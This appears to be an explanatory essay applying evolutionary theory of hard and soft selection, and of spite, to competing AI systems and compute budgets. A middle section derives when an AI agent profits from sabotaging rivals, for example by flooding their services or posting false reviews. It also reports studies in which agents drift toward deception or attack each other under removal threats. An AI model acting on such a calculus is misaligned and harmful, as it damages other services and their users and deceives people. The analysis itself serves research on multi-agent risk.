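In *Brassica rapa*, the species that includes turnips, the balance between hard and soft selection depends heavily on crowding. *Hard and soft selection on phenology through seasonal shifts* (2015) compared the seed production of plants that emerged early and late. Among neighbors that had emerged at the same time as they had, early plants produced up to 1.5 times as many seeds as late ones. In mixed plantings, early plants suppressed their late neighbors and produced up to 38 times as many seeds. The paper used a version of contextual analysis to separate the two kinds of selection. They were about equally strong at low density, but soft selection was five times as strong as hard selection at high density.

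Goodnight also describes a field study of the wildflower *Impatiens capensis*, which has no obvious groups. The researchers tried neighborhoods of increasing size around each plant and found that plants more than 25 centimeters away had little influence, so they used that distance as the edge of the contest. When they measured success by the plant's closed, self-pollinating flowers, the coefficients were roughly equal and opposite, as in soft selection. When they used its open flowers, the neighbors' traits made no detectable difference. The result can therefore depend on the measure of success, and it could also differ for an AI system depending on whether success is measured in customers or computing time.

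### Wade's split

Contextual analysis is easy to confuse with an older calculation. Wade divides the effect of selection on a population's average score into a part that arises within groups and a part that arises between them:

Change in average score = average Cov(w, z) within groups + Cov(W, Z) between groups

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. W is a group's average success, and both w and W are measured relative to the whole population's average.

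In the call centers, the average score per phone line starts at 20. The hard rule raises it to 22.5. Half of this increase is within groups, because the better agent in each center gains lines, and half is between groups, because North grows to 50 lines while South shrinks to 30. The soft rule produces the same within-group increase but no between-group increase, because each center keeps its 40 lines, so the average rises only to 21.25.

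So the group term is zero under soft selection in Wade's split and under hard selection in contextual analysis. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021) traces the disagreement to different assumptions about causes. Contextual analysis assumes that an individual's score has its own effect, whoever else is in the group. Wade's split treats the score as an advantage over the other members. The paper concludes that statistics alone can't show which assumption is right, so finding out requires intervening and seeing what changes.

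For rival AI systems, this dispute is mostly about terminology. On either account, an agent under the soft rule loses lines when its colleague improves, and b₂ measures that loss. Wade's between-group part is useful instead for testing whether groups with better members end up with more slots.

A more serious problem is that groups may differ in ways nobody has measured. Suppose North is busier and leases 60 lines, while South leases 40. Each center still divides its own lines by the soft rule, so North's agents get 35 and 25 lines and South's get 25 and 15. Every agent has five more lines than its score. The regression therefore gives b₂ = 0, and selection looks perfectly hard even though each center's total is fixed. Bourrat warns about such hidden factors, including a group's resources.

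He also shows that the average score may leave out something important. In his example, two groups have the same average, but the best type leaves four offspring in one and five in the other. Ranking rules can produce larger differences. If the top two of four agents win places, an agent that scores 25 wins a place against rivals with 40, 20 and 15 but not against rivals with 26, 26 and 23, even though both sets of rivals average 25.

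### An experiment with potted plants

Experimenters can avoid most hidden differences between groups by assigning individuals to the groups themselves. In *Experimental evidence of inbreeding depression for competitive ability and its population-level consequences*, Walker and Spigler (2024) did this with *Sabatia angularis*, a North American wildflower that can fertilize itself. Selfed seeds, which have only one parent, tend to grow into weaker plants than outcrossed seeds, which have two.

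The researchers planted 10 to 640 seeds in each of 429 pots. The seeds were all selfed in 159 pots, all outcrossed in 154, and half of each in 116. Plants came up in 236 pots. The researchers measured leaf area about 30 and 90 days after germination began.

At 90 days, outcrossed plants were clearly larger than selfed ones in pots with few plants. In pots with ten or more, average size did not differ significantly among the three mixtures. Better plants in a crowded pot therefore didn't produce more leaf in total, as expected under soft selection when the pot's resources are limited. Doubling the number of plants reduced average size by about a third in the all-outcrossed pots, and by less in the others.

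Plants also varied more in size within the mixed pots than within the others. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all plants are the same size and approaches 1 if a single plant has nearly all the leaf area, averaged 0.36 in the mixed pots and 0.30 in the others. This is consistent with strong plants taking resources from weak ones, but Walker and Spigler couldn't tell the plants in a mixed pot apart. They acknowledge that putting large and small plants together could explain some of the difference.

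### A simulated market for AI systems

Adding a system reverses the removal test. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated ten users who put factual questions to competing language models. At each step, five users asked one question each. They chose a model according to their current preferences, with a little random exploration, then updated those preferences based on whether the answer was correct. Six models competed for 100 steps, and a seventh joined them for another 100.

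The researchers ran this once with Qwen3, the most accurate model, as the newcomer, and once with DeepSeek V3.2, which was about average. They report market shares, which convert into the following numbers of questions:

| Model | Before Qwen3 joined | After | Before DeepSeek joined | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | – | 180 | 258 | 289 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 147 | 147 | 74 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 105 | 58 | – | 60 |
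| Llama 3.3 | 72 | 28 | 53 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 | 69 | 22 | 48 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS | 64 | 32 | 37 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43 | 33 | 30 | 16 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The total is always 500 because every simulated user has to ask a question and choose exactly one model. This design sets softness to 1, so the results can't show how soft a real market is. Losses can still be uneven. Under the softness formula, every model would have lost 36% when Qwen3 joined, but Kimi lost nothing and Grok lost 68%.

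When DeepSeek joined, Qwen3 and Kimi even gained questions, probably because users were still learning which models answered correctly and kept moving to the better ones. Comparing results before and after DeepSeek joined mixes this learning with the effect of the newcomer. A run of 200 steps without a newcomer would separate the two effects.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a newcomer to a highly concentrated market struggles to win the share that its accuracy would justify, but the evidence for this is weak. As a newcomer, DeepSeek got 12.0% of the questions, below the 13.2% that its accuracy implied. But it finished with only 11.6% in the other simulation, where it was present from the start.

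### Outages, withdrawals and new models

*Demand for LLMs* (2025) examines the release of new models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one connection. Use of a new model rises quickly and settles within weeks. Some releases mainly attract new users, while others mainly take demand from existing models, so a single measure of softness for the whole AI market would be misleading.

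A company's permanent withdrawal of a model is an imperfect removal test, because companies usually announce withdrawals in advance and offer a successor. Users may leave before the withdrawal date, and most may move to the new version. Rivals then gain little, even if they would have gained a lot had the company itself disappeared.

Outages are closer to a true removal because they are sudden, and they have become common. Ookla, a company that collects users' reports of technical problems, counted 51 days of serious disruption across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). With so many outages, researchers could average the responses across them and detect effects too small to see in a single outage.

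The published figures don't yet allow this calculation. Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025) reports that searches for the Chinese model DeepSeek rose by 109% and searches for Claude by 95% during a ChatGPT outage on June 10, 2025. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* describes the same 109% as a rise in traffic, but searching for a service is different from using it. Even a doubling of DeepSeek's use might have replaced only a small part of what ChatGPT lost. To estimate softness, one would need to know how many tasks ChatGPT lost and how many additional tasks its rivals handled.

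### How the test can mislead

An event that takes down one system may also affect its rivals. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Claude and Grok began to have problems shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, and that ChatGPT followed at 10:43. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) also lists Gemini. Anyone using Claude's failure as a removal test would have seen ChatGPT fail too, and might have concluded that ChatGPT gains nothing when Claude is down. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet that covered the simultaneous problems at Claude and ChatGPT, reported no verified evidence that users leaving Claude had overloaded ChatGPT.

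Smaller shared shocks are harder to notice. Suppose one of five equal services fails on a holiday, when demand for all of them is 10% lower than usual. Under completely soft selection, the other four grow to 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 times their usual size. That 12.5% gain is half the 25% expected on a normal day, so softness appears to be about 0.5. Comparing them with the same services in a country that had the holiday but not the outage would correct the error.

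Market share alone can't show whether one system's loss is another's gain. When one of five equal services disappears, each of the others goes from 20% to 25% of the market even if it gains no customers. In a growing market, a system's use can also rise while its share falls. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) covers six months in which weekly use of the leading models on OpenRouter roughly tripled, so if a model's share had halved over that period, its use would still have grown by about half.

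Short tests can make selection look harder than it is. In the *Sabatia* experiment, crowding had not yet reduced the plants' size at 30 days, and signs of soft selection appeared only at 90 days. Customers may also respond slowly. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that most firms concentrate their use on a single model. Such a firm may wait out a three-hour outage but switch if its supplier closes for good.

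A service that is already at capacity also can't grow when a competitor fails, however many people try to switch to it. Anthropic blamed one Claude outage on "unprecedented demand", according to Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*.

The number of slots may also change over longer periods. A phone manager who has leased 80 lines will divide all 80 among the agents this month, even if every agent gets worse, but can lease fewer next year. Selection is then soft at first and harder later. The choice of period can matter a lot. Fortune (2026) reported that visits to ChatGPT's website fell in December 2025 while visits to Gemini's rose, but that both rose in January.

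Finally, the observer may count too few systems as rivals and miss the ones that gain. Lisk estimated how the price of one AI product on OpenRouter affects use of the others. When a product's price rises by 1%, use of another product in the same group, open-source or proprietary, rises by about 0.126% on average, compared with about 0.008% for a product in the other group. Most switching between products therefore stays within a group, so an observer who looked for an open-source model's lost users only among proprietary models would miss most of them.

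Lisk's data cover only OpenRouter, so he had to assume a share of demand outside it, which he set at half of the total market in every week. Assuming a third instead hardly changes the ratio between the two figures, but it increases the estimated fall in a product's own use after a 1% price increase from 0.78% to 1.10%. The data are therefore better evidence of which products compete with each other than of how many customers leave OpenRouter altogether, and softness depends on both.

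## Working out when harming a rival pays

Under soft selection, a system gains when a rival gets worse, whatever the cause, so it could gain by harming the rival. An AI agent might flood a rival's service with requests, post bad reviews of it or buy up data the rival needs. But an attack usually sets the attacker back too, for example by using up computing time or leaving its own work undone.

### Deriving the condition

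Suppose N systems all have the same performance, g. One of them, the actor, attacks a rival. The attack lowers the actor's performance by c and the rival's by d.

If the number of slots is fixed and systems divide them in proportion to performance, each system starts with 1/N of the slots. After the attack, the actor's performance is g − c and the total is Ng − c − d, so the actor gains if

(g − c) / (Ng − c − d) > 1/N

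Multiplying out gives Ng − Nc > Ng − c − d. The Ng terms cancel, which leaves

d > (N − 1)c

An actor with one rival gains from harming it if the damage exceeds the actor's own loss from causing it. With nine rivals, the damage has to be more than nine times that loss, because the actor bears the whole loss while the eight bystanders take most of the slots that the victim loses.

If the number of slots can change, the softness formula gives the actor K(g − c)/(Ng − c − d)^a copies instead of Kg/(Ng)^a. The attack reduces the actor's performance by a fraction c/g and total performance by a fraction (c + d)/(Ng). For small effects, the actor gets back about a times the second fraction in copies, so the attack pays if a(c + d)/(Ng) > c/g. This simplifies to

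d > c(N − a)/a

The right-hand side equals c(N/a − 1), so halving the softness raises the required damage exactly as much as doubling the number of systems does. The table shows the required damage as a multiple of the cost.

| Number of systems | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 19 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 49 |
| 10 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| 100 | 99 | 199 | 999 |

As a approaches 0, the required damage grows without limit. At a = 0, the rival's performance has no effect on the actor's copies, so the actor loses c by attacking and gains nothing.

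An attack that lowers the performance of m rivals by d each benefits the attacker under fixed slots when md > (N − 1)c. If it hurts all N − 1 rivals equally, the condition becomes d > c, however many rivals there are. A false rumor about all of a company's competitors may therefore be worth spreading even in a crowded market, where a rumor about only one of them might not be.

Ranking rules need a separate calculation because small changes in performance often don't change who wins a place. Before the bad update, the phone manager's two places went to agents A and B, who scored 35 and 30, while C scored 20. If C gives up one point to take 12 from B, it beats B by 19 to 18 and goes from no lines to 40. If it takes only nine points from B, it still gets no lines. C gains nothing by attacking D, which already ranks below it.

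### A worked example

Two AI systems have 100 copies each, and each would normally grow by a factor of 1.2. One attacks the other, which lowers the actor's growth factor by c = 0.05 and the victim's by d = 0.2. The actor grows to 115 copies, and the victim stays at 100. If there is room for only 200 of these 215 copies, and both systems shrink in proportion, the actor ends with 200 × 115/215, or about 107.

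| Contest | Actor's copies without the attack | Actor's copies | Victim's copies | Each bystander's copies | Actor's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two systems, 200 slots | 100 | 107 | 93 | – | 50% → 53.5% |
| Two systems, room for every copy | 120 | 115 | 100 | – | 50% → 53.5% |
| Ten systems, 1,000 slots | 100 | 98 | 85 | 102 | 10% → 9.8% |
| Ten systems, room for every copy | 120 | 115 | 100 | 120 | 10% → 9.8% |

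When the number of slots is fixed, the same attack gains the actor seven copies in a contest between two but loses it two copies in a contest among ten. Because d is four times c, the actor breaks even in a contest among five. With 500 slots, it would end with 500 × 115/575 = 100 copies, the same number it would have had without attacking.

In a contest between two rivals, the approximate condition predicts that the attack benefits the attacker if a is above 0.4. The exact formula gives a threshold of 0.39, so the approximation works well even for a fairly damaging attack.

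These figures assume that the victim doesn't fight back. If the systems attack each other, each changes by a factor of 1.2 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.95, so both shrink.

| | 200 slots | Room for every copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither attacks | 100 each | 120 each |
| One attacks | 107 for the attacker, 93 for the victim | 115 for the attacker, 100 for the victim |
| Both attack | 95 each | 95 each |

With 200 slots, the two systems face a prisoner's dilemma in which attacking is the betrayal. If both attack, they damage each other so much that they can't fill ten of the slots. When there is room for every copy, neither system has a reason to attack, even in retaliation.

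### Copies and share

In a contest of two, the attack raises the actor's share from 50% to 53.5% whether or not slots are limited. But when there is room for every copy, the actor ends up with five fewer copies than if it had left its rival alone. A company that measured success by market share would think the attack had worked in both cases.

The gap widens if the attack continues. If there is room for every copy, the attacker has 405 copies and 80% of the market after ten steps. Without the attacks, it would have had 619 copies and 50%.

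The aggressive system's share therefore grows even though aggression reduces its own numbers, so share is a poor measure of whether an attack has benefited the attacker.

An attack raises the actor's share when d > (N − 1)c, however soft the selection is. So anyone who rewards systems for their share creates the same incentive to attack as a fixed number of slots would, even where there is room for all of them. Developers also create this incentive when they train AI agents by scoring them against one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests avoiding selection on relative performance in tasks that involve several agents. It lists competition between agents as one of several ways training might favor spite.

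### Hamilton's negative relatives

The condition for fixed slots matches a result from evolutionary biology. W.D. Hamilton had a theory of why animals help their relatives, and in 1970 he extended it to cases where they harm others. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors an act if RB > C, where C is the fitness the actor loses, B is the fitness the recipient gains, and R is their relatedness. Harm makes B negative, so a harmful act that also reduces the actor's fitness can satisfy the rule only if R is negative.

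A negative relative sounds impossible, but relatedness in this theory is a comparison with the population average. R is negative if the recipient is less likely than an average member of the population to carry the actor's genes. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, works out how negative it can be. The actor's average relatedness to the whole population, including itself, has to be zero. It makes up 1/N of the population and its relatedness to itself is 1, so

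1/N + ((N − 1)/N)R = 0

and R = −1/(N − 1). Putting this into Hamilton's rule, with B = −d and C = c, gives d/(N − 1) > c. This is the same condition as before.

In a population of two, R is −1. In a population of 1,000, it is about −0.001, so a spiteful act would have to harm the rival 999 times as much as it harms the actor for selection to favour it. Hamilton concluded that spite could matter only in tiny populations that were probably dying out anyway. He called it the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree". *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) also finds that spite becomes rarer in larger populations when selection is strong. It models the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing.

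Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, argue that spite is less restricted than this suggests, because N should count only the individuals that compete with one another. In some fig wasps, wingless males hatch, mate and die inside a single fig, so each male competes for mates only with the few other males there, however many wasps live elsewhere. Males of some species have jaws that can cut off a rival's head. Similarly, if two AI assistants compete for one office's licenses, N is two, even if thousands of assistants exist.

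Competition can also be partly local. If L is the proportion of competition that takes place within the group, and k is the proportion of the group that belongs to the actor's own family, Gardner gives the relatedness between a toxin-producing bacterium and its victims as

R = −Lk/(1 − Lk)

When the actor has no family in the group, k is 1/N, and Hamilton's rule becomes d > c(N − L)/L. This is the softness condition with L in place of a. Either number can reduce what the actor gains from its rival's loss, but for different reasons. Some of the rival's slots disappear when selection is not completely soft, and outsiders take some of them when competition is not completely local.

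### Is it spite or selfishness?

Biologists define a selfish act as one that benefits the actor and harms the recipient, and a spiteful act as one that harms both. In the contest between two rivals for 200 slots, the actor ends with 107 copies instead of 100. It gains more from attacking than it loses, so calling the attack spiteful seems odd.

Robert Boyd raised this objection in 1982. Gardner and West replied in 2004 that their calculation already counts the benefit of reduced competition as part of negative relatedness, so an act can still be spiteful when some of this benefit reaches the actor. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, which West wrote with Patel and Biernaskie in 2020, instead counts every effect that returns to the actor as the actor's own gain or loss. Under this method, an attack on randomly chosen rivals can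 succeed only if the actor gains overall, which makes the attack selfish. Both methods predict the same attacks, so the dispute is about what to call them and why they succeed.

By this definition, true spite requires the actor to spare its relatives. Suppose one developer owns three of the ten systems competing for 1,000 slots, and one of them attacks another company's system. The attacker falls from 100 copies to 98, but its two sister systems rise from 100 to 102 each. The attack is spiteful because the attacker loses copies, but it still succeeds by raising the developer's total from 300 to 302.

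If the attacker chose its victim at random from the other nine systems, it would hit a sister system two times in nine. The developer would then expect about 298 copies, fewer than without the attack. In general, random attacks increase the developer's total only when d > (N − 1)c, which is also when they benefit the attacker itself. Attacks aimed only at outsiders benefit a developer with k of the N systems when d > c(N − k)/k. With three of ten systems, the damage d has to exceed only about 2.3 times the attacker's loss c, instead of nine times.

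Distinguishing selfish from spiteful harm helps predict attacks. Selfish harm requires only that the contest be small enough. Spiteful harm can occur in a larger contest, but the attacker has to recognize systems from the same developer. Someone who checked only whether the attacking system gained would miss the developer's reason for wanting the attack.

Patel and colleagues apply their argument to "super-territories", territories larger than an animal needs, and find that holding one is selfish, because the benefit comes back to the owner through its own offspring. Earlier researchers had suggested that animals might hold them out of spite, to keep others from breeding. In the model, a larger territory reduces the owner's fertility but also takes resources from its neighbors, so the owner's surviving offspring face less competition. Selection favors a territory of size 1/(sN), where s is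 the fertility lost per additional unit of territory and N is the size of the whole population. Halving the population therefore doubles the favored size.

### An experiment with poisonous bacteria

In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on bacteria that can infect people. One strain makes a toxin that kills another strain. Making the toxin slows the producers' growth, and a cell may have to burst to release it. The toxin spares cells with the same toxin genes because they are immune to it.

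Their model divides bacteria among many patches. Producers grow at a rate of 1 − c. Sensitive cells grow at 1 − d in a patch with producers and at 1 in a patch without them. A proportion L of competition takes place within each patch, and producers make up a proportion p of the whole population. If a single cell founds each patch, the toxin never meets a victim and producers can't gain. If two randomly chosen cells found each patch, the producers' success relative to their competitors is approximately

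1 + (1 − p)[L(c + d)/2 + (1 − L)pd − c]

Producers gain if d > c when all competition is local, as expected for a contest between two, and if pd > c when all competition is global. Toxin producers can therefore gain even under global competition if they are common enough, because together they lower the average growth of the whole population.

The size of this effect depends on the producers' initial share of the population. If c is 0.01, d is 0.1 and producers start at 10%, they gain about 4% per round on their competitors under local competition and nothing under global competition. If they start at 50%, they gain 2.25% under local competition and 2% under global. Above 55%, they gain more under global competition.

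The experiment used six test tubes for each population and combined two treatments in all four possible ways. Each tube started with only one strain in half the populations and with an equal mix of both strains in the other half. For global competition, the researchers pooled all the tubes and started the next six from the pool, so a tube with more growth contributed more. For local competition, they kept the tubes separate and removed this advantage. They repeated the cycle for five transfers and ran each combination six times, always starting with 50% producers.

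| | One strain per tube at the start | Both strains in each tube at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global competition | Sensitive strain took over every population | Producers gained |
| Local competition | No significant change | Producers gained |

Both treatments had statistically significant effects, but mixing the strains mattered much more (F = 43.16, P < 0.0001) than the scale of competition (F = 6.08, P < 0.015). F compares the variation a treatment explains with the remaining variation, so a larger value means a clearer effect.

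The result for the scale of competition is weaker evidence about harm than it seems, because some of the effect came from tubes that started with one strain, where the toxin had no rivals to kill. Local competition helped the producers in those tubes only because their slow growth was no longer a disadvantage. But the researchers started with 50% producers, a proportion at which their model predicts that the scale of competition matters little. A test with fewer producers might have found a larger effect.

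The evidence that the toxin itself causes the producers' advantage is stronger. In a separate test, producers did far better than the sensitive strain when they shared a tube, and a mutant that no longer made the toxin did not. Producers could also invade when they started as 1% of the population. But at very low numbers, their toxin killed too few competitors to make up for the burden of producing it.

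The number of new tubes in the global treatment was fixed, so one strain's gain was still the other's loss. The treatment was therefore not hard selection in the sense used for AI systems. Pooling the tubes made the contest larger, as going from two systems to ten does in the worked example.

People may react to the scale of competition in a similar way. Cason, Riedl and colleagues varied that scale in a laboratory experiment and found that participants did more harm to strangers when competition was local (*Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others*).

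### Firms that hurt themselves to hurt others more

Economists have had a similar debate about which firms survive. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the largest possible profit. He compared firms to travelers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. The travelers on that road keep going, and the others run out of gas.

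The travelers are under hard selection, because one traveler's luck doesn't affect another's. But Alchian also writes that firms earn profits by being better than their competitors: "As in a race, the award goes to the relatively fastest". Any firm that makes a profit survives, which is a threshold rule, but its competitors help determine whether it makes one. Lowering a rival's profit could push the rival out of business, but this can't help a firm that is already profitable unless it gains some of the rival's customers.

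Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, challenges Milton Friedman's related claim that profit maximization is a good summary of what firms need to do to survive. Schaffer argues that the claim can fail when firms have market power, meaning that a single firm can affect the market price. A firm can then give up some profit in a way that costs its competitors more. This makes it less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but still more likely to survive than its competitors.

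In a simple example, two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If each sells four units, the price is 4 and each earns 16, which is the most either can earn while the other sells four. If one firm raises its sales to five, the price falls to 3, so that firm earns 15 and its rival earns 12. The firm has given up 1 to cost its rival 4, the same ratio as in the attack between AI systems.

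If any positive profit is enough to survive, both firms survive and the aggressive firm gave up profit for nothing. If a firm's chance of survival rises with its profit, the aggressive firm has reduced its own chance, but its rival's by more. Schaffer's result is therefore about aggressive firms' share of the survivors, which can be larger than their share of the original firms even if each would have been safer without its aggression. An aggressive firm is better off in absolute terms only if its rivals' failures bring it enough extra business to make up for the profit it gave up.

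How much a firm can harm its rivals by selling more depends on its market power. One firm among thousands can barely affect the price, so it does its competitors almost no damage. In a market with only a few firms, one firm's extra sales lower the price for all of them, which harms every rival at once.

If each of the two firms tries to maximize the difference between its own profit and the other's, each sells six units, whatever the other does. The price falls to zero and neither makes any profit. Customers benefit, which makes harming a rival with low prices importantly different from sabotaging it.

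### What AI experiments have tested

Researchers have tested very little of this on evolving populations of AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses how selection could favor undesirable traits in AI agents, and notes that evolution plausibly favored spite towards outsiders in humans. But testing the harm condition requires agents that can give up some of their own resources to damage a rival, pass this tendency on, and leave more or fewer copies as a result. Experiments so far have included only some of these features.

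The agents in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues can't affect one another. If they could, the rules would reward some attacks. If one of the five most profitable agents bankrupted a rival, it would have a one in five chance of filling the empty place with a copy of itself. The attack would cost it money, but it would lose no copies as long as it stayed solvent and among the top five.

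In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents can rewrite their own instructions while they compete for contracts. Across 50 scenarios, they drifted towards deception even when honest strategies could succeed. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that each agent changes by reflecting on its own experience, so this isn't selection within a population. The agents won contracts by misrepresenting their own abilities, which takes work from rivals but doesn't involve sacrificing anything to harm them.

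Researchers have used simulations that allow direct attacks to study other questions. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, put six language-model agents in a small grid world to gather resources for two team projects. Every ten turns, the program removed the agent that had contributed least. The researchers write that harming a competitor becomes rational, because reducing its contribution is as useful for survival as increasing one's own. But harming a competitor helps an agent survive only when it changes who comes last, so an agent that is already safe gains nothing from attacking.

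However, they selected sets of rules that all the agents in a simulation followed, rather than individual agents. They scored each set on the group's productivity and survival, with a penalty for conflict. Under a set of rules that encouraged sabotage, the agents completed 26% of their projects and none survived. Under the best evolved rules, the agents completed 91% without any conflict. Selecting whole groups can therefore produce peaceful rules even when individuals have some reason to fight, but these results don't show whether an aggressive agent would spread within a group.

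Language models can also become more aggressive without evolution. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, told models in a debate that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another model rated their answers for behaviors such as exaggeration and personal attacks. In debates on social issues, the average rating rose from 0.27 to 1.18. Adding a fair judge who commented on the quality of each proposal lowered it to 0.71.

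With ten debaters instead of four, the rating was 0.92. The harm condition also predicts less aggression in larger groups, but this result is weak evidence for it because the six added models may have been politer. How a model behaved also had no effect on how many copies it left.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) comes closer, because its agents can attack one another and reproduce. In one run, an agent with a selfish prompt decided that another selfish agent was its most dangerous competitor because they were the same type. It attacked at once, though its prompt didn't require this, reducing the other's health from 20 to 14, and kept attacking until a group of other agents killed the victim. The selfish agents ended up outnumbered, much as a developer loses copies when one of its systems attacks another.

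*More Bang For Your Buck* (2014) let small self-copying programs compete for space on a grid and evolve the ability to explode, which could kill nearby competitors. Some programs could also sense how many of their 24 closest neighbors were relatives, and the study found that this made exploding more effective. That result fits the argument that self-destructive harm depends on sparing relatives, but the programs were far simpler than language models.

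Pilgrim and colleagues' market could test the condition directly if agents could lower their own growth by one unit to lower a random rival's by four, and if the program divided a fixed number of places in proportion to growth. Prompts that encourage attacks should then spread in contests of two, three or four agents, give no advantage or disadvantage in contests of five, and die out in larger ones. If the program instead gave every agent room to grow, attacking should never leave an agent with more copies, although it would still increase the attacker's share in the smallest contests.

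## Fixed compute budgets

A system benefits most easily from attacking a rival when the number of slots is fixed, and the compute budget often fixes that number. But budgets stay fixed for different lengths of time, from a few hours in an automated search to a year or more in a laboratory.

### Searching on a set budget

Successive halving is a way to find a good candidate without testing all of them fully. A program gives every candidate a small test, drops the worse half, gives the survivors a bigger test, and repeats until one is left. Suppose a team has $640 to choose among 16 coding agents:

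| Round | Agents tested | Spent on each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | $10 | $160 |
| 2 | 8 | $20 | $160 |
| 3 | 4 | $40 | $160 |
| 4 | 2 | $80 | $160 |

The two finalists each get $150 of testing, while an agent eliminated in the first round gets $10. An equal split would have given each agent $40.

The budget pays for a fixed amount of testing, and agents get a share of it by ranking above the others, so selection is soft. Eight of the 16 agents go through to the second round whether all of them are excellent or all are useless.

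Hopeless entrants do little harm here. If 16 of them join, the same $640 has to cover five rounds of $128. The first round eliminates all the newcomers and none of the original 16. Each finalist gets $124 of testing in total instead of $150.

In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) tested successive halving on the recorded results of AI agents. Each candidate combined a language model with a scaffold, the program that lets the model read files, edit code and run tests. On the main benchmark, 34 candidates had each tried to fix the same 48 software faults. Testing every candidate on every fault would cost $5,399.89. They simulated cheaper searches and measured how much each method cost to make an acceptable choice 80% of the time. A choice was acceptable if the agent was affordable to run and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best affordable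 agent.

Successive halving needed $353.62, or 6.55% of the full cost. The table compares it with testing every candidate on randomly chosen tasks.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Successive halving | Random tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software | $354 | $756 |
| USACO | Programming contests | $73 | $73 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | $25 | $25 |
| CORE-Bench | Reproducing research | $744 | $1,292 |
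| GAIA | General assistance | $1,172 | Target not reached |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | $156 | $235 |
| AssistantBench | Web research | $82 | $201 |

The tie on SciCode means little, because no two candidates there were statistically distinguishable and any affordable choice counted as acceptable.

These figures are based on the assumption that the program knows the cost of each test in advance. In practice, nobody knows how many tokens an agent will use until it has finished. Without this assumption, successive halving was the cheapest method on only four of the seven benchmarks. Searches could also exceed their budget. On the software benchmark, with a budget of 10% of the full cost, every simulated search overspent, by $3.04 on average.

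With a very small budget, the program can also drop agents without testing them. The smallest budget in the main comparison was 1% of the full cost, or $54 for the software benchmark. An average attempt at one task cost about $3.31, so $54 pays for about 16 attempts, fewer than half the number of candidates. The program ranks untested candidates below tested ones, and Srinivasan and Menzies acknowledge that this may count against expensive agents in particular.

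Luck also affects which agents are selected. Suppose two equally good agents get different results on six tasks. The probability that all six differences favor the same agent is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With five tasks it is about 6%, which misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. An agent therefore has to win at least six more tasks than its rival to be distinguishable from it, which is a gap of 12.5 percentage points on a set of 48 tasks. Even on the full set, 40% of the pairs of candidates were too close to tell apart, and early rounds use far fewer tasks. When limited to a quarter of the full cost, successive halving found the most accurate affordable agent only 60.5% of the time, although its choices were on average just 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the best.

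In all these searches, the budget stays fixed until the search ends, even if the search finds better agents. An early-stopping rule ends the search when further testing seems unlikely to improve the choice, so the total compute used depends on the candidates. In one test on the software benchmark, early stopping used 16 percentage points less of the budget but reduced the proportion of acceptable choices from 76% to 61%.

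### Archives and niches

A search can keep its low-scoring candidates. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that evolves coding agents, keeps every variant that can still edit code, however low its score. Storing an agent takes almost no resources, so new agents never displace old ones, and selection for a place in the archive is hard.

The compute for making and testing new variants is still limited, so selection becomes soft when the program picks parents. An agent's chance of being the next parent rises with its score and falls with the number of offspring it already has. Suppose three agents have chances in the ratio 2:1:1 and the remaining budget allows 80 modifications. If the ratio stays the same, they can expect to be parents 40, 20 and 20 times. If a fourth agent joins with a weight of 4, the first three can expect only 20, 10 and 10. All three remain in the archive, and any of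 them may still produce an important descendant later, whereas successive halving permanently removes the candidates it drops.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides candidate programs into niches and keeps the best one in each. The niches might be combinations of size and speed, such as "small and slow" or "large and fast". A new program competes only with the holder of its niche. It replaces the holder if it scores higher and is discarded otherwise. A mediocre small program can therefore survive alongside an excellent large one.

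This makes competition local. Even with 100 niches, only two programs compete for each place, and a program benefits most easily from harming a rival when it has only one. The basic version of MAP-Elites then picks parents at random from all the filled niches. With 50 niches filled and enough compute for 1,000 new programs, each program holding a niche can expect to be the parent of 20. This stage has crowding but no soft selection, because filling another 50 niches would halve that number, while an improvement in one niche doesn't change it for the others.

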